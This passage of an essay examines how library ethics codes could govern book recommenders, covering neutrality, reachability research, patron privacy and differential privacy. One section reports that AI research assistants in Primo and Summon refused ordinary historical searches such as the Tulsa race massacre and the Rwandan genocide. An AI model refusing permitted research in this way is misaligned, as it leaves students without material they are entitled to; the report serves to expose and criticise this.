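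### Who can enforce a code

ALA does not enforce its code against anyone. In a Q&A last amended in 2019, its ethics committee explains that the association could only expel members or censure people and institutions. Because expulsion can damage a career, American antitrust law requires good cause or a fair hearing, with a lawyer and an appeal. ALA says it lacks the money for such trials. The committee adds that only professions that can withdraw a licence or certificate seem to have enforceable codes.

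The association once tried to enforce the Library Bill of Rights. From 1969, a series of committees investigated complaints, many of which also involved employment disputes. The last committee ran out of funding in September 1992.

IFLA is even more modest and states in its code's preamble that "full compliance with this code is not expected". Almost 700 people answered a survey about the code in 2025. According to IFLA's summary, reproduced in *A Constant Priority, But Changing Responsibilities* (Price, 2025), they strongly agreed that its themes, including privacy and neutrality, still matter. They also described a generally "soft" approach to upholding such codes. The 2026 guidance has no penalties either, and McAuley described its message as "Here's what to consider."

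A principle is easier to enforce once somebody with power over the library or its suppliers adopts it. ALA encourages libraries to adopt the code as local policy so that employers can act on violations. Many American states also protect the confidentiality of library records by law. infoDOCKET's *Library Patron Privacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of these laws in all fifty states and the District of Columbia that examines whether they still protect patrons when libraries use AI and outside vendors. The contract may matter most for a recommender that a library buys. ALA wants libraries to ask vendors how ranking works and whether they can control it, but often accepts a documented limitation when the vendor will not cooperate.

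This weak authority is a problem for van Otterlo's plan to turn professional codes into executable rules. ALA describes its principles as "broad statements" that "cannot and do not dictate conduct" in particular situations, but a program needs definite rules to rank a list. Whoever writes the program must make the decisions that ALA's code deliberately left to librarians' judgement, and the software will apply those decisions more strictly than ALA has ever applied the code to people.

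Librarians' own ideas about AI also tend towards supervision. Kautonen and Gasparini analysed notes from two workshops with 45 Scandinavian library staff in 2022. Of 154 coded remarks, 59 concerned responsible mechanisms, such as an AI strategy or working with users, and two concerned privacy and transparency. In the exercises, participants planned activities and imagined how a strategy might fail, which encouraged answers about process. Still, the remarks suggest that a specification written by librarians might contain many duties and few formulas.

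### Neutrality and social justice

A recommender built on both codes would inherit a dispute about neutrality. IFLA commits librarians "strictly" to neutrality in collections, access and service. ALA's code does not use the word, as a presentation for Ex Libris (2025), a Canadian library association, points out, but it does require librarians to give unbiased responses and to separate their personal convictions from their professional duties. Since 2021 it has also required them to advance social justice, and librarians disagree about whether this is compatible with neutrality.

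The argument over neutrality dates back to at least 1972, when David Berninghausen published "Social Responsibility vs. the Library Bill of Rights" in Library Journal. *Neutrality and Its Discontents* places the essay among the most vigorous defences of neutrality. The argument resurfaced in early 2021, when an ALA resolution blamed "neutrality rhetoric" for encouraging white supremacy and fascism and told a working group to find alternatives. The group considered "radical empathy", "trauma-informed response" and "cultural humility". RA for All (2022), a blog for readers' advisors, held that the new ninth principle "literally tells us to stop being neutral". RA for All later described the group's final report as demanding that ALA's board distance itself from the language of neutrality.

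Critics of neutrality argue that libraries cannot avoid taking sides. Chris Bourg, the director of libraries at MIT, made this case in American Libraries' *Are Libraries Neutral?*. A community chooses between competing interests when it decides whether to share books, how much to spend on them and where to put the library. ALA now states that "library work is not neutral" and distinguishes equity from treating everyone the same. On this view, equal treatment preserves whatever disadvantages people already have. The biased subject headings and classifications that Daniil describes are good evidence for this, since a librarian can apply them impartially to every book and still make some subjects harder to find.

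Defenders of neutrality worry that a library that takes sides will lose some patrons' trust. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Revisiting Libraries and the Contested Terrain of Neutrality* (2024) gives the example of a library that publicly celebrates or laments an election result, which tells patrons who disagree that they do not belong. Caleb May, a founder of the Association of Library Professionals, wants librarians to offer material impartially and without endorsing a political perspective. In the U.S. Department of Education's *Reviving Library Neutrality in an Age of Activism*, he accuses ALA of making activism a professional requirement. Heterodox Academy, which promotes viewpoint diversity in universities, finds some of the ninth principle's language hard to reconcile with the first eight.

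But May's own proposal is not clearly neutral. He wants librarians to choose and place books according to the "standards and sensibilities" of their communities. If most residents dislike a viewpoint, following their sensibilities could mean hiding it, which the Library Bill of Rights forbids. The ninth principle has a similar weakness, because it tells librarians to correct inequity without saying who decides when an inequity exists or how much correction is enough.

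Some sources propose compromises on neutrality. The Scholarly Kitchen suggests that libraries take a clear position on the broad issues in ALA's code and stay neutral on narrower political and social ones. *The Role of Multidimensional Library Neutrality in Advancing Social Justice*, published in an ALA journal, argues that a suitably broad form of neutrality can serve social justice.

A recommender makes part of the disagreement about neutrality easier to see. Suppose authors from minority groups wrote 20 per cent of a library's books but account for 8 per cent of its loans. A system that ranks by past loans and uses no information about authors will give their books roughly 8 per cent of the exposure, or less if there is popularity bias. Someone who thinks neutrality means ignoring who wrote a book will leave the ranking alone, while someone who takes IFLA's "most balanced access" as the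 goal may want to raise that share towards 20 per cent, also in the name of neutrality. The ninth principle could justify going above 20 per cent if the collection underrepresents these authors. A critic can reply that any such correction requires the library to classify authors by background and favour some of them, and that the loans may reflect what patrons want to read.

So the choice is partly between two meanings of neutrality, one about how the system treats books and one about what patrons end up seeing. A specification must define which one it requires, so that the programmer doesn't have to pick. Neither side, though, defends selling places on the list, and both would object if a librarian secretly raised the weight of books that match her own politics.

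### What libraries have put into policy

Few libraries had turned such principles into AI policies before ALA adopted its guidance. *AI Policy for Public Libraries* (Park, 2026) reports a survey of 327 public library workers that the research and advocacy group Library Futures ran in spring 2026. Nine per cent said their library had an AI policy, 21 per cent said it was writing one, 53 per cent said it had none, and 17 per cent did not know. These figures are only a rough guide because the respondents were individual workers rather than a representative sample of libraries. They also do not measure any effect the guidance has had since.

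Existing policies do not always clearly cover recommenders. Seattle Public Library's *Library Use of Artificial Intelligence* defines AI to include systems that make recommendations, so it should cover a book recommender. A policy that covers only generative AI would miss most recommenders. Information Today's *A Comparative Analysis of Public Library Generative AI Policies* (2026) examined documents from 16 public library systems and found that most favoured "responsible innovation", though they differed widely in how much risk they would accept.

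Most of the 29 respondents in Park's survey whose libraries had a policy called it "not at all useful" for evaluating AI tools or for considering ethics and privacy. Fifteen of them identified gaps. Twelve said their policy did not adequately cover use by patrons, and ten said it lacked a good process for evaluating or approving new tools, the stage at which a library could ask what a recommender maximizes.

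## Intellectual freedom as a rule for ranking

The Library Bill of Rights forbids libraries to exclude a work because of its views, but a recommender leaves out almost everything. If a library owns 50,000 titles and its website has room for ten suggestions, 49,990 titles do not appear. Even a ranked list of the whole collection has to put some title last. A rule that protects intellectual freedom therefore has to specify which reasons for a low position are unacceptable, because it cannot forbid low positions altogether.

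### Selection and censorship

Librarians had the same difficulty with shelves. In his 1953 essay *Not Censorship But Selection*, Lester Asheim pointed out that two books cannot occupy the same place on a shelf, so some are always easier to reach than others. No library can afford or house everything, either. A patron who cannot find *Ulysses* goes without it whether customs officers kept it out of the country, a pressure group forced it off the shelves or the librarian decided not to buy it. Asheim still thought selection differed from censorship, and more than fifty years later Pinnell-Stevens's *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace* called his essay the definitive statement of the difference.

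In "Not Censorship but Selection" (1953), Lester Asheim conceded that librarians and censors use much the same standards: the author's sincerity, literary quality, the likely effect on readers and the customs of the community. He argued that they apply them differently. A selector looks for reasons to keep a book and judges the whole of it by its contents. A censor looks for reasons to reject it, and seizes on isolated words or on the author's politics, race or private life. A librarian who turns a book down because she expects complaints is also censoring, even if she has nothing against it herself.

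The distinction between keeping and rejecting disappears in a ranking formula. Adding 0.1 to the score of every book without swear words produces the same order as subtracting 0.1 from the score of every book with them, because only the differences between scores affect the order. Nobody can tell from the list whether the designer meant the rule as a reward or a penalty.

Asheim's other tests are easier to apply to ranking, because they concern the evidence used to judge a book. Anyone who can read the formula can see whether a score depends on the author's nationality, a count of swear words or a list of titles that have drawn complaints. His principle forbids demoting a book on those grounds, but a book may still rank low because it is about something else, is in a language the patron cannot read, or is out of date, like a 1994 travel guide. Popularity is a harder case, because a library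 that ranks by loans is not looking for reasons to reject anything, yet books with unpopular opinions may end up at the bottom. Asheim would probably not call that censorship, but he also wanted selectors to increase the number of viewpoints expressed.

A book's place in a list, unlike its place on a shelf, can also depend on who is looking, so a book ranked last for one patron may be ranked first for another. If a book is ranked last for every patron, whatever they do, the effect is much the same as if the library did not own it.

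### Keeping viewpoint out of the formula

A designer could turn the principle into a constraint that no input to the score may represent a viewpoint and no filter may remove books because of their viewpoint. A library can check this if the vendor discloses what the system uses.

But other data can carry the same information. Suppose readers of conservative memoirs rarely borrow progressive ones, and vice versa. A collaborative filter without political labels will still separate the two groups of books, because it relies on loan records. If one group has few readers, its books will seldom be recommended to anyone else. Publishers, subject headings and authors' names can also indicate viewpoint, and a content-based recommender that ignored all of them would have little data left to use.

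The rule also needs an exception for patrons who ask for a viewpoint, so that someone who wants the case against nuclear power can get it. Auditors checking whether the ranking puts one side at a disadvantage will need the viewpoint labels that the formula is not allowed to use.

### Guaranteeing a minimum of exposure

In another version, the library divides its collection into parts, for instance by subject or language, and guarantees each part a minimum share of the places in its lists. If patrons see 1,000 lists of ten in a week, there are 10,000 places. A part with 2 per cent of the titles would have a proportional share of 200 places, and the library might guarantee it half of those, or 100. The re-ranking step can enforce this minimum.

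The best reason for a floor is that the library has already selected these books. If the recommender never shows a whole part of the collection, it undoes the librarians' work, even if nobody intended that. A floor also covers disadvantages that come from loan patterns, which a rule about inputs would miss.

However, the system could fill all 100 places with the same bestseller. A minimum number of showings for every title would prevent that, but with 50,000 titles, even equal treatment would show each one only once in five weeks, usually to somebody with no interest in it. The effect also depends on how the library divides the collection. A guarantee for books about politics would not protect any particular political viewpoint, and protecting each viewpoint would require staff to label the books.

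Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021) point out in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* that re-ranking and similar corrections examine one round of recommendations and ignore what users might do in response. The average across all patrons can meet the floor even if a patron who would love the neglected books has no way to get the system to show them to her.

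### Reachability

In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) call an item reachable for a user if she can get the system to recommend it by changing her record in ways the system allows. She might change her old ratings, for example, or rate the items the system has just suggested. They measure recourse, the share of unseen items that a given user can reach, and availability, the share of all items that at least one user can reach.

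Suppose a library's system records loans of two books, P and Q. For each patron, it scores every other title by adding up that title's similarity to whichever of the two the patron has borrowed.

| Title | Score after borrowing P | Score after borrowing Q | Score after borrowing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Z | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

If the page has room for one suggestion, a patron who borrows P sees X, a patron who borrows Q sees Y, and a patron who borrows both sees one of those two. No patron sees Z, whatever they have borrowed. The scores of X and Y average 0.4 for each book borrowed, while Z scores 0.35, so at least one of them always ranks above Z. Nobody has objected to Z, and the formula doesn't use its viewpoint, so the ranking wouldn't break a rule about inputs.

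With two slots, a patron who borrows only P sees X and Z, and one who borrows only Q sees Y and Z. A patron who borrows both sees X and Y, so Z disappears even though it resembles both books. She can bring it back only by deleting a loan from her record, if the library lets her. Whether Z is reachable therefore depends on the page layout and the patron's controls as well as on the similarities between books.

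A dislike button would change the result again. If a patron marked P and Q as disliked and the system counted each as −1, X and Y would score −0.8 and Z would come first with −0.7. Z would then be reachable even with one slot, but only for patrons who claim to dislike the books most like it. Dean and colleagues account for this kind of problem by also measuring difficulty, which is how far a user's ratings would have to move from her existing or predicted ones.

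They also prove a general result for models that describe each item by a set of learned numbers and recommend one item at a time. If these numbers are treated as coordinates, the model can recommend only the items at the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains all the items. An item inside the shape always scores lower than one further out. X, Y and Z form a triangle, so Z is a corner, and the library could recommend it if loans could count against a book.

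### What the experiments found

Dean and colleagues tested models of different sizes on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films from the recommendation site MovieLens. In the smallest model, which described each film by 16 numbers, about 60 per cent of the films passed a test of availability to users who had rated fewer than 100 films. In the two largest, which used 256 and 512 numbers per film, about 99 per cent passed. The test can fail films that are in fact reachable. The films that failed tended to have fewer ratings and lower average ratings than the rest, although some equally unpopular films passed.

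In a sample of 100 users, people with short histories could reach more films with smaller models, because a larger model gives a user full control only if she can change more ratings. This matters for a library where many patrons have borrowed only a few books. Users could also reach slightly more films by rating five random ones than by rating the system's top five suggestions.

Curmei and colleagues extended the idea to systems that choose partly at random. For such a system, they ask how likely a user can make it that an item appears:

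ρ*(u, i) = the maximum, over all actions a open to user u, of P(the system recommends i after a)

In the example above, the system might choose each title with a probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is its score and β sets how strongly the system favours high scores. With β = 10, a patron who has borrowed at least one of the two books can raise her chance of seeing X to 91 per cent by borrowing only P, but she cannot raise her chance of seeing Z above 16 per cent. With β = 50, the best chance is almost 100 per cent for X and about 0.3 per cent for Z. Curmei and colleagues prove that, as the choice becomes less random, the best chance of seeing an item approaches 100 per cent if the item is reachable and zero if it is not. Randomness means that Z is sometimes shown, but the patron does not control when.

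They then compared two kinds of model on about a million film ratings. A neighbourhood model scores films by their similarity to films the user has rated, much like the library's system in the example. Matrix factorization describes both users and films by learned numbers. In both, films with higher average ratings were far more likely to be recommended, with rank correlations of 0.95 in the neighbourhood model and 0.87 in matrix factorization. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders match exactly. When users could rate their next ten suggestions in whatever way would most help a given film, the correlation fell to 0.57 in matrix factorization but barely changed in the neighbourhood model, at 0.94.

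Curmei and colleagues conclude that the neighbourhood model's bias persists whatever users do. That may be too strong, because in another of their tests, users of this model gained much more influence by editing old ratings than by rating the next suggestions. The finding also does not apply directly to library loans. It concerns films with high average ratings, and when the researchers measured popularity by the number of ratings instead, they found no discernible bias.

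Curmei and colleagues show that a designer can make every film reachable without making the predicted ratings less accurate. The designer adds one number to each film's description so that every film becomes a corner of the shape. Each user starts with a zero in the matching place, so the predictions stay the same until she changes her ratings. The proof assumes that users can give ratings of any size and can change enough of them. Loan records give a patron much less control because they show only whether she borrowed a book.

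Reachability also has a weakness as a rule for libraries, because it describes what a determined patron could achieve, and somebody who has never heard of Z has no reason to try. A system could leave every book reachable and still require two loans before it recommends one side of an argument and thirty before it recommends the other. A library that adopts the test should therefore compare how hard books are to reach across subjects and viewpoints. It could do so as a process duty, by running the test after each change to the system and checking which titles fail. Dean and colleagues suggest building reachability into a model's training but leave that to future work.

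### Routes that bypass the recommender

The non-personalized routes that ALA recommends are worth keeping partly because they let patrons find books that a recommender doesn't suggest. Any patron can find a known title in the catalogue with a few keystrokes, whatever she has borrowed, and the search needs no record of her past loans. Subject browsing helps patrons who know what they want to read about but not which books exist. If both work well, patrons can find every book in the collection even if the recommender's suggestions are narrow.

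This meets only part of the requirement. A title search is useless to somebody who does not know the title, and if a subject heading has 4,000 books under it, they still have to be listed in some order. Browsing also depends on the headings, which have the biases that Daniil describes. Asheim distinguished making a book available from making it as accessible as every other book, and thought the second was impossible. The catalogue can make books available, while the rules about inputs and exposure are meant to make access fairer.

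The catalogue also has to remain a plain, unfiltered list of what the library holds. Software companies now sell libraries AI assistants that turn a question into a catalogue search, and a filter in the assistant can prevent the search from running.

### AI research assistants that refused topics

Primo and Summon are discovery systems from Ex Libris, a software company owned by Clarivate. Both now include Research Assistant. According to Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant*, a language model turns the user's question into several versions of a search query, which the system runs on a central index of scholarly material. The system re-ranks up to 30 of the results, picks five and has the language model write an overview from their abstracts. *Empower your Research and Discovery with Primo and Summon Research Assistant* (Kuchar and Bloch-Winkler, 2025) presents the assistants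 as help for people who get too many results or struggle to turn an idea into a precise search.

The Summon version appeared in March 2025. Within a week, librarians reported that it gave an error message for "Tulsa race riot" and "Tulsa race massacre". Singley then tested other topics in a preview version at a school library in North Carolina, and *We Couldn't Generate an Answer for your Question* reports that searches on the Rwandan genocide, the Armenian genocide, lynching in the United States and Covid data all failed. Ex Libris replied that the errors came from its AI provider's safeguards, which its own applications did not control, and suggested that users try "tulsa black wall street" instead. Singley expected that a student who saw the error would change topic and tell nobody.

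In September, Clarivate's *Guardrails for Responsible AI* (2025) gave a fuller answer. The makers of language models and the cloud companies that host them filter questions and answers for content such as violence or self-harm. Clarivate acknowledged that its filters had sometimes been too sensitive and said it had adjusted the settings. Searches on genocide and civil rights history now returned results, while requests for instructions on building weapons did not. The vendor evidently had more control over the filtering than the first reply suggested.

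A week later, librarians at Winona State University tried again. According to their guide, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Research*, "genocide in Palestine" and "War in Gaza" now worked, but "Gaza War" and "COVID-19" still produced errors. The last two may have failed because they were too short, rather than because their topics were sensitive. Primo requires at least two words and ten characters, according to Ex Libris's documentation, and each of these searches has only eight characters. The same rule might explain five of the thirteen failed searches on Singley's list, including "lynching" and "january 6", if it already applied in Summon at the time, but it cannot explain "Rwandan genocide" or "Tulsa race massacre". Questions that are too short produce the same error message as blocked topics, so users cannot tell why a search failed.

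The blocked material stayed in the libraries' catalogues. Illinois Tech's *When AI Shadowbans Research* compares the result to shadowbanning, in which a platform hides posts without deleting them. By Asheim's tests, the filter behaved like a censor, because it reacted to isolated words to prevent harm, regardless of what the sources contained. But it blocked material on the Armenian genocide whatever its viewpoint, so to prevent such failures a library must extend its rule to cover topics as well as viewpoints. Testing reachability exposes the problem more directly, since a librarian can search for a list of difficult subjects and see which ones fail, as Singley did.

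The assistant also leaves out some material for commercial reasons. Ex Libris lists news content and collections from Elsevier, JSTOR, DataCite and Condé Nast among the exclusions, and says some providers are still discussing generative AI tools. The assistant can't return an article from those collections, whatever its topic or viewpoint. Nobody has censored the articles, but a student who relies on the five sources can't know what is missing unless the library tells her.

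### Chatbots as evidence against books

Officials have also used AI to decide which books a library should not hold. In *Using AI to Comply With Book Bans Makes Those Laws More Dangerous*, Patel (2023) warned that tools like ChatGPT flag too many books. Schroeder and Winters, in *AI Harm Report*, also criticized the use of generative AI to carry out Iowa's book ban because, according to them, such programs cannot interpret context accurately.

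The practice has grown since then, according to *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections* (Stroshane, 2026), written for ALA's Office for Intellectual Freedom. Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor of Texas, threatened to cut funding for school districts whose libraries held any of 2,266 listed books. Stroshane reports that AI generated most of the list, which Patrick took from an organization that Stroshane describes as Christian nationalist.

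Stroshane's main objection is that a chatbot's answer depends on the question. If a district's prompt refers to a political or religious group's rating scale, the answer will reflect that group's values. To demonstrate this, he asked ChatGPT to summarize the educational merits of books on the list, including Ellen Hopkins's *Crank*, and it described each one favourably. He treats these answers as rebuttals of the case for removal, but a prompt that asks only for merits is also one-sided. The exercise shows that neither kind of answer is good evidence about a book. Asheim's contrast between looking for reasons to keep a book and looking for reasons to reject it is visible in the wording of a prompt, though it disappears in a scoring formula.

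Stroshane wants any error to favour access. If a chatbot finds no educational value in a book, trained educators and librarians who have the full text should decide. The same precaution makes sense for ranking. A library might refuse to treat a chatbot's "vulgar" label as grounds for removing a book, but still buy a recommender that uses the label as an input. The book would then rank lower without anyone having decided that it should.

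### Little v. Llano County

A professional code may forbid removing books for their viewpoint even where the law does not. According to PBS's *Supreme Court declines to hear appeal on Texas book ban case*, a group of residents in Llano County, Texas, asked the county's library commission to remove certain books. The commission ordered the librarians to comply, and other residents sued. A federal judge ordered the books' return in 2023. In May 2025, the full Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that order and dismissed the free speech claims.

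KRGV's *Llano County library book removals allowed* describes two grounds in Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan's majority opinion. The first is that patrons cannot use a right to receive information to challenge which books a public library keeps. K-12 Dive quotes the court as saying that the plaintiffs wanted "a brave new right" to taxpayer-funded library books. The second is that a library's choice of books is government speech. Texas Policy Research's *The Llano County Ruling and the Future of Texas Library Policy* explains that this matters because the Free Speech Clause limits how a government regulates other people's speech, but not how it expresses its own views.

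Duncan added that a disappointed patron can buy the book or borrow it from a friend. His argument resembles the claim that a recommender does no harm as long as the catalogue works, but it is weaker because searching a catalogue is free and buying a book is not. Asheim had also considered whether controlling only her own institution clears a librarian of the charge of censorship. He thought it did not, because in many communities the library was the only real source of books.

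On December 8, 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case (SCOTUSblog, *Little v. Llano County*). The Fifth Circuit's ruling therefore remains in force in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, as the plaintiff Leila Green Little told Publishers Weekly (*Supreme Court Denies Petition to Hear Little v. Llano County*, 2025). The refusal does not mean that the Supreme Court agrees with the ruling, and courts in other states need not follow it. School Library Journal's *Supreme Court Will Not Hear Little v. Llano County* reported that related cases might still reach the Supreme Court. The county's lawyer had urged the Court to wait until other appeals courts had considered the question.

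If choosing books is government speech, a court could easily treat a library's ranking of recommendations the same way. Patrons in these three states would then have little hope of using the First Amendment against a recommender that ranked books low for their viewpoint. The ruling still allows a Texas library to prohibit this practice through local policy or a vendor's contract, but the rule would last only as long as the library's governing body supported it. In Llano County, the officials in charge of the library ordered the books removed, and a professional code gave the librarians no power to overrule them.

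Ranking would also make such an order harder to detect. Residents of Llano County knew which books the county had removed and could sue over them. If the county had instead told a vendor to give those books a score of zero, they would have stayed in the catalogue, and someone would have had to test the recommender to discover that it was suppressing them.

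## Patron privacy as a limit on the data

A recommender that learns from loans needs records of which books the same person borrowed, and many libraries delete those records when the books come back. According to its *Confidentiality Policy*, Solano County Library in California keeps no history of borrowed items, with two exceptions, one of which is for lost or damaged items for which it charges a fee. CARLI, a consortium of academic libraries in Illinois, promises in its *Privacy Notice* to store personal information only as long as a transaction or service requires.

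Libraries delete records because a promise of confidentiality has limits. ALA's *Privacy* distinguishes privacy, which lets people look for information without fear of judgement, from confidentiality, which means the library does not disclose what it knows about them. Even if a library promises confidentiality, a court may order it to hand over the reading histories it stores, or a hacker may steal them. Once the library has deleted a history, nobody can get it from the library.

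### What state laws protect

ALA's code asks librarians to keep private what patrons look for, consult and borrow, and most American states legally require at least part of this. Every state except Kentucky and Hawaii has a law on the confidentiality of library records, as does Washington, D.C., according to ALA's *State Privacy Laws Regarding Library Records*. Patrons in Kentucky and Hawaii rely on opinions from the attorney general instead. *Library Patron Privacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Daignault, Lim and Ferri, 2026), a survey of all fifty states current to December 2025, shows how much these protections differ.

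Some laws cover far more than loans. California's Government Code section 7927.105 includes database searches and requests for information. Oregon's law is narrower and lists patrons' contact details and circulation records that name a person. New Mexico protects any record that identifies a patron when combined with other available information. Its law might still protect a loan file in which a library had replaced names with numbers, while Oregon's might not.

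Most states allow disclosure with the patron's consent or under a court order, and many allow disclosure needed to run the library. State rules on children's records differ. New Jersey lets parents see a child's records only if the child asks, Vermont gives access to parents of children under twelve, and New Hampshire opened all of a minor's records to parents in January 2026. If a recommender in New Hampshire kept a fifteen-year-old's reading history, her parents could therefore see it.

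Several states, including Alabama, Arkansas and Mississippi, also let libraries release statistics from de-identified records for research and planning. The survey warns that a library could use this exception to send data to an AI company, which might then work out who the patrons were.

### Where a recommender touches the records

Suppose the horror reader's library wants to show, for each book, what else its borrowers borrowed. The library starts collecting data about her when she checks out a book or opens a catalogue record. Storing the data is a bigger change, because the library now has to keep records of her loans after she returns the books, long enough to find patterns in them. Training combines her loans with everyone else's, and the resulting model can contain information about her even after the library deletes those records. For example, if only she borrowed a certain pair of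 books, the model's count of 1 for that pair comes from her loans alone. The lists that other people see are derived from such counts. A vendor that hosts the system may have access to her data at every stage.

Before libraries had computers at the desk, some had patrons sign a card that went back into the book, so the next reader could see who had borrowed it. In 1988, Tennessee's attorney general concluded that this practice disclosed confidential records, as Daignault and colleagues recount. A recommender's output leaves out the names, but this may not be enough to protect patrons' privacy.

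In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, with numbers in place of their names, for the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve its recommender. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99 per cent of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. This was possible because hardly anyone shares the same combination of films, even when many people have seen each one. Narayanan and Shmatikov also found the records of two subscribers by comparing the data with a small sample of public reviews on the film site IMDb. Netflix cancelled a second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from the Federal Trade Commission.

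Netflix had released the ratings themselves. A library would show only lists of related books, but in 2011 Joseph Calandrino and colleagues, including Narayanan and Shmatikov, found that changes in such lists can also reveal what a person did. Suppose a neighbour has talked with the horror reader about four books the reader borrowed. If a guide to bankruptcy joins the lists for all four on the same morning, the neighbour can guess that the horror reader borrowed it too. The researchers tested such attacks on public data from several websites, including Amazon and LibraryThing, where readers catalogue their own books. The risk is especially high in a small library, where a single loan can change the lists.

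### Matching books by their descriptions

Content-based matching can avoid other patrons' records altogether. LIBRA, the early system in *Content-Based Book Recommending Using Learning for Text Categorization*, asks a user to rate some books from 1 to 10 and collects the words in their descriptions, reviews and subject terms. It then divides each rating r into a liked share of (r − 1)/9 and a disliked share that makes up the rest. If a word appears nine times in the description of a book rated 8, LIBRA counts it as seven appearances in liked books and two in disliked ones. It ranks unread books by the odds that the user will like them:

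odds = P(liked)/P(disliked) × Π P(word | liked)/P(word | disliked)

The product covers all the words in a book's description. LIBRA can also explain a suggestion by listing the words that contributed most and the user's ratings that gave those words their weight.

In one test, a user rated 500 randomly chosen science books and liked 31 per cent of them. After LIBRA had learned from 20 of those ratings, the user liked 97 per cent of its top three suggestions. LIBRA did less well at first with science fiction, where the same user liked 20 per cent of the books. The user liked 67 per cent of its top three science fiction suggestions after 20 ratings and 90 per cent after 450. Each result comes from one person's taste, so other readers might need to rate more or fewer books.

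Patrons have to rate books, and their ratings are themselves a record of reading, though a program could keep that record on the patron's own device. LIBRA also depended on other people more than its method suggests. Its book descriptions came from Amazon and included customers' comments and lists of related titles that Amazon had derived from its customers' behaviour. A library that wants to avoid such data needs another source of good descriptions.

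### Pairs of titles within one anonymous visit

BibTip, which Karlsruhe University in Germany developed between 2002 and 2007, uses other people's behaviour without recording who they are. According to Mönnich and Spiering (2008), BibTip logs the title and a session number when someone opens a title's full record in the catalogue. It then counts how many sessions included each pair of titles. Booklens, the Danish recommender, also uses clicks from sessions, along with old loan data.

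People often look at unrelated books in one visit, so BibTip needs a way to discard chance pairs. It borrows one from Andrew Ehrenberg's theory of repeat buying, which predicts how often shoppers will buy the same products if their purchases are independent. Among the titles that appear at least once in the same session as a given book, the theory predicts that the share appearing in exactly r sessions with it will be

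P(r) = −qʳ / (r ln(1 − q))

BibTip estimates q, which lies between 0 and 1, from the average count after leaving out the highest fifth of the counts. It recommends titles at those values of r where chance would explain fewer than half of the titles observed.

Users of the Karlsruhe catalogue had viewed 124 other titles in the same sessions as the textbook *Infrared and Raman Spectroscopy*. Without the 24 titles that shared the most sessions with it, the average was 1.41 shared sessions per title, which gives a q of about 0.479.

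| Sessions shared with the textbook | Titles observed | Titles expected by chance | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 73.5 | No |
| 2 | 25 | 17.6 | No |
| 3 | 8 | 5.6 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 2.02 | No |
| 6 | 1 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 13 or more | 19 | Less than 0.01 | Yes |

BibTip recommended 20 titles. The four titles with four shared sessions narrowly missed, since chance would explain 50.4 per cent of them.

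BibTip's designers had practical reasons for preferring catalogue views to loans. Views include reference books that can't be borrowed, and people look at more books than they borrow. Loans also depend on how many copies are available. So in this case the more private source also provided more data. In a survey at Karlsruhe in 2005 and 2006, users rated the service 4.21 out of 5 on average.

BibTip's privacy protections prevent it from connecting one visit with another. A reader who looks up *The Exorcist* in March and *Dawn* in June adds nothing to the count for that pair, and everyone sees the same list of recommendations. Rarely viewed books often have no list. In 2008, Karlsruhe had lists for about 200,000 of its 1,000,000 titles. Mönnich and Spiering considered this sufficient, because about 80 per cent of searches usually concern 20 per cent of titles. They also suggested that a title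 without recommendations was probably of little interest to users, and that libraries could take this into account when developing their collections. A library that followed this suggestion would risk neglecting books because few people had come across them.

BibTip, now a company, says in its privacy statement that its session cookie cannot be tied to a person's identity and that browsers normally delete it when they close. It also says it never stores IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. To detect attacks, it scrambles each address with a random string that changes from time to time and exists only in the server's memory. The address still reaches the company's server, so a library using the service must trust the company to do what it says.

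Anonymity also makes it impossible to determine how many people contributed to a BibTip count. A researcher who opened the same two records in six separate sessions could produce a recommendation by herself.

### Opt-in histories and minimum counts

A library could instead delete loan records by default and let patrons choose to keep a reading history. The recommender would use a patron's history for her own suggestions and, if she gave separate permission, to improve other people's. She could delete the history at any time, although the library might then have to retrain the model to remove the influence of that data.

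A court can still order a library to disclose a history that a patron has chosen to keep, and in New Hampshire a minor's parents can see their child's. The library also gets less data when patrons must opt in. If one patron in ten takes part and participants are typical of all patrons, a pair of books that 2,000 people borrowed will have a count of about 200, and a pair that 12 people borrowed will have a count of about one. Participants may not be typical, since people who worry about others learning what they read are less likely to join.

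A minimum-count threshold gives some protection to the patrons whose data the library uses. The library might show a pair of books only if at least 20 different patrons had borrowed both, which would hide any pair that only one person borrowed. But someone who knows that 19 patrons have borrowed both books learns that another has done so when the pair appears. The library must also tell patrons apart while it counts them, which BibTip's anonymous sessions do not allow.

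### Differential privacy and the price of rare books

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can learn about one person from published results, even if they already know everything about everybody else. It works by adding random noise. Let D and D′ be two sets of loan records that differ only in one patron's loans, and let M be the procedure that turns records into published counts. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every such D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

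P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 1, including one patron's loans can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely as it would be without them. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

The usual method for counts draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has a scale of

b = Δ/ε

Here Δ is the most that one patron can change all the counts combined. The chance that the noise is above t or below −t is e^(−t/b).

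Suppose each patron may affect at most 20 pair counts, by one each. Then Δ is 20, and with ε = 1 the noise on each count has a scale of 20. For a pair of books that 2,000 people borrowed, the published count will fall between 1,940 and 2,060 about 95 per cent of the time. For a pair that 12 people borrowed, the noise will be larger than the count 55 per cent of the time.

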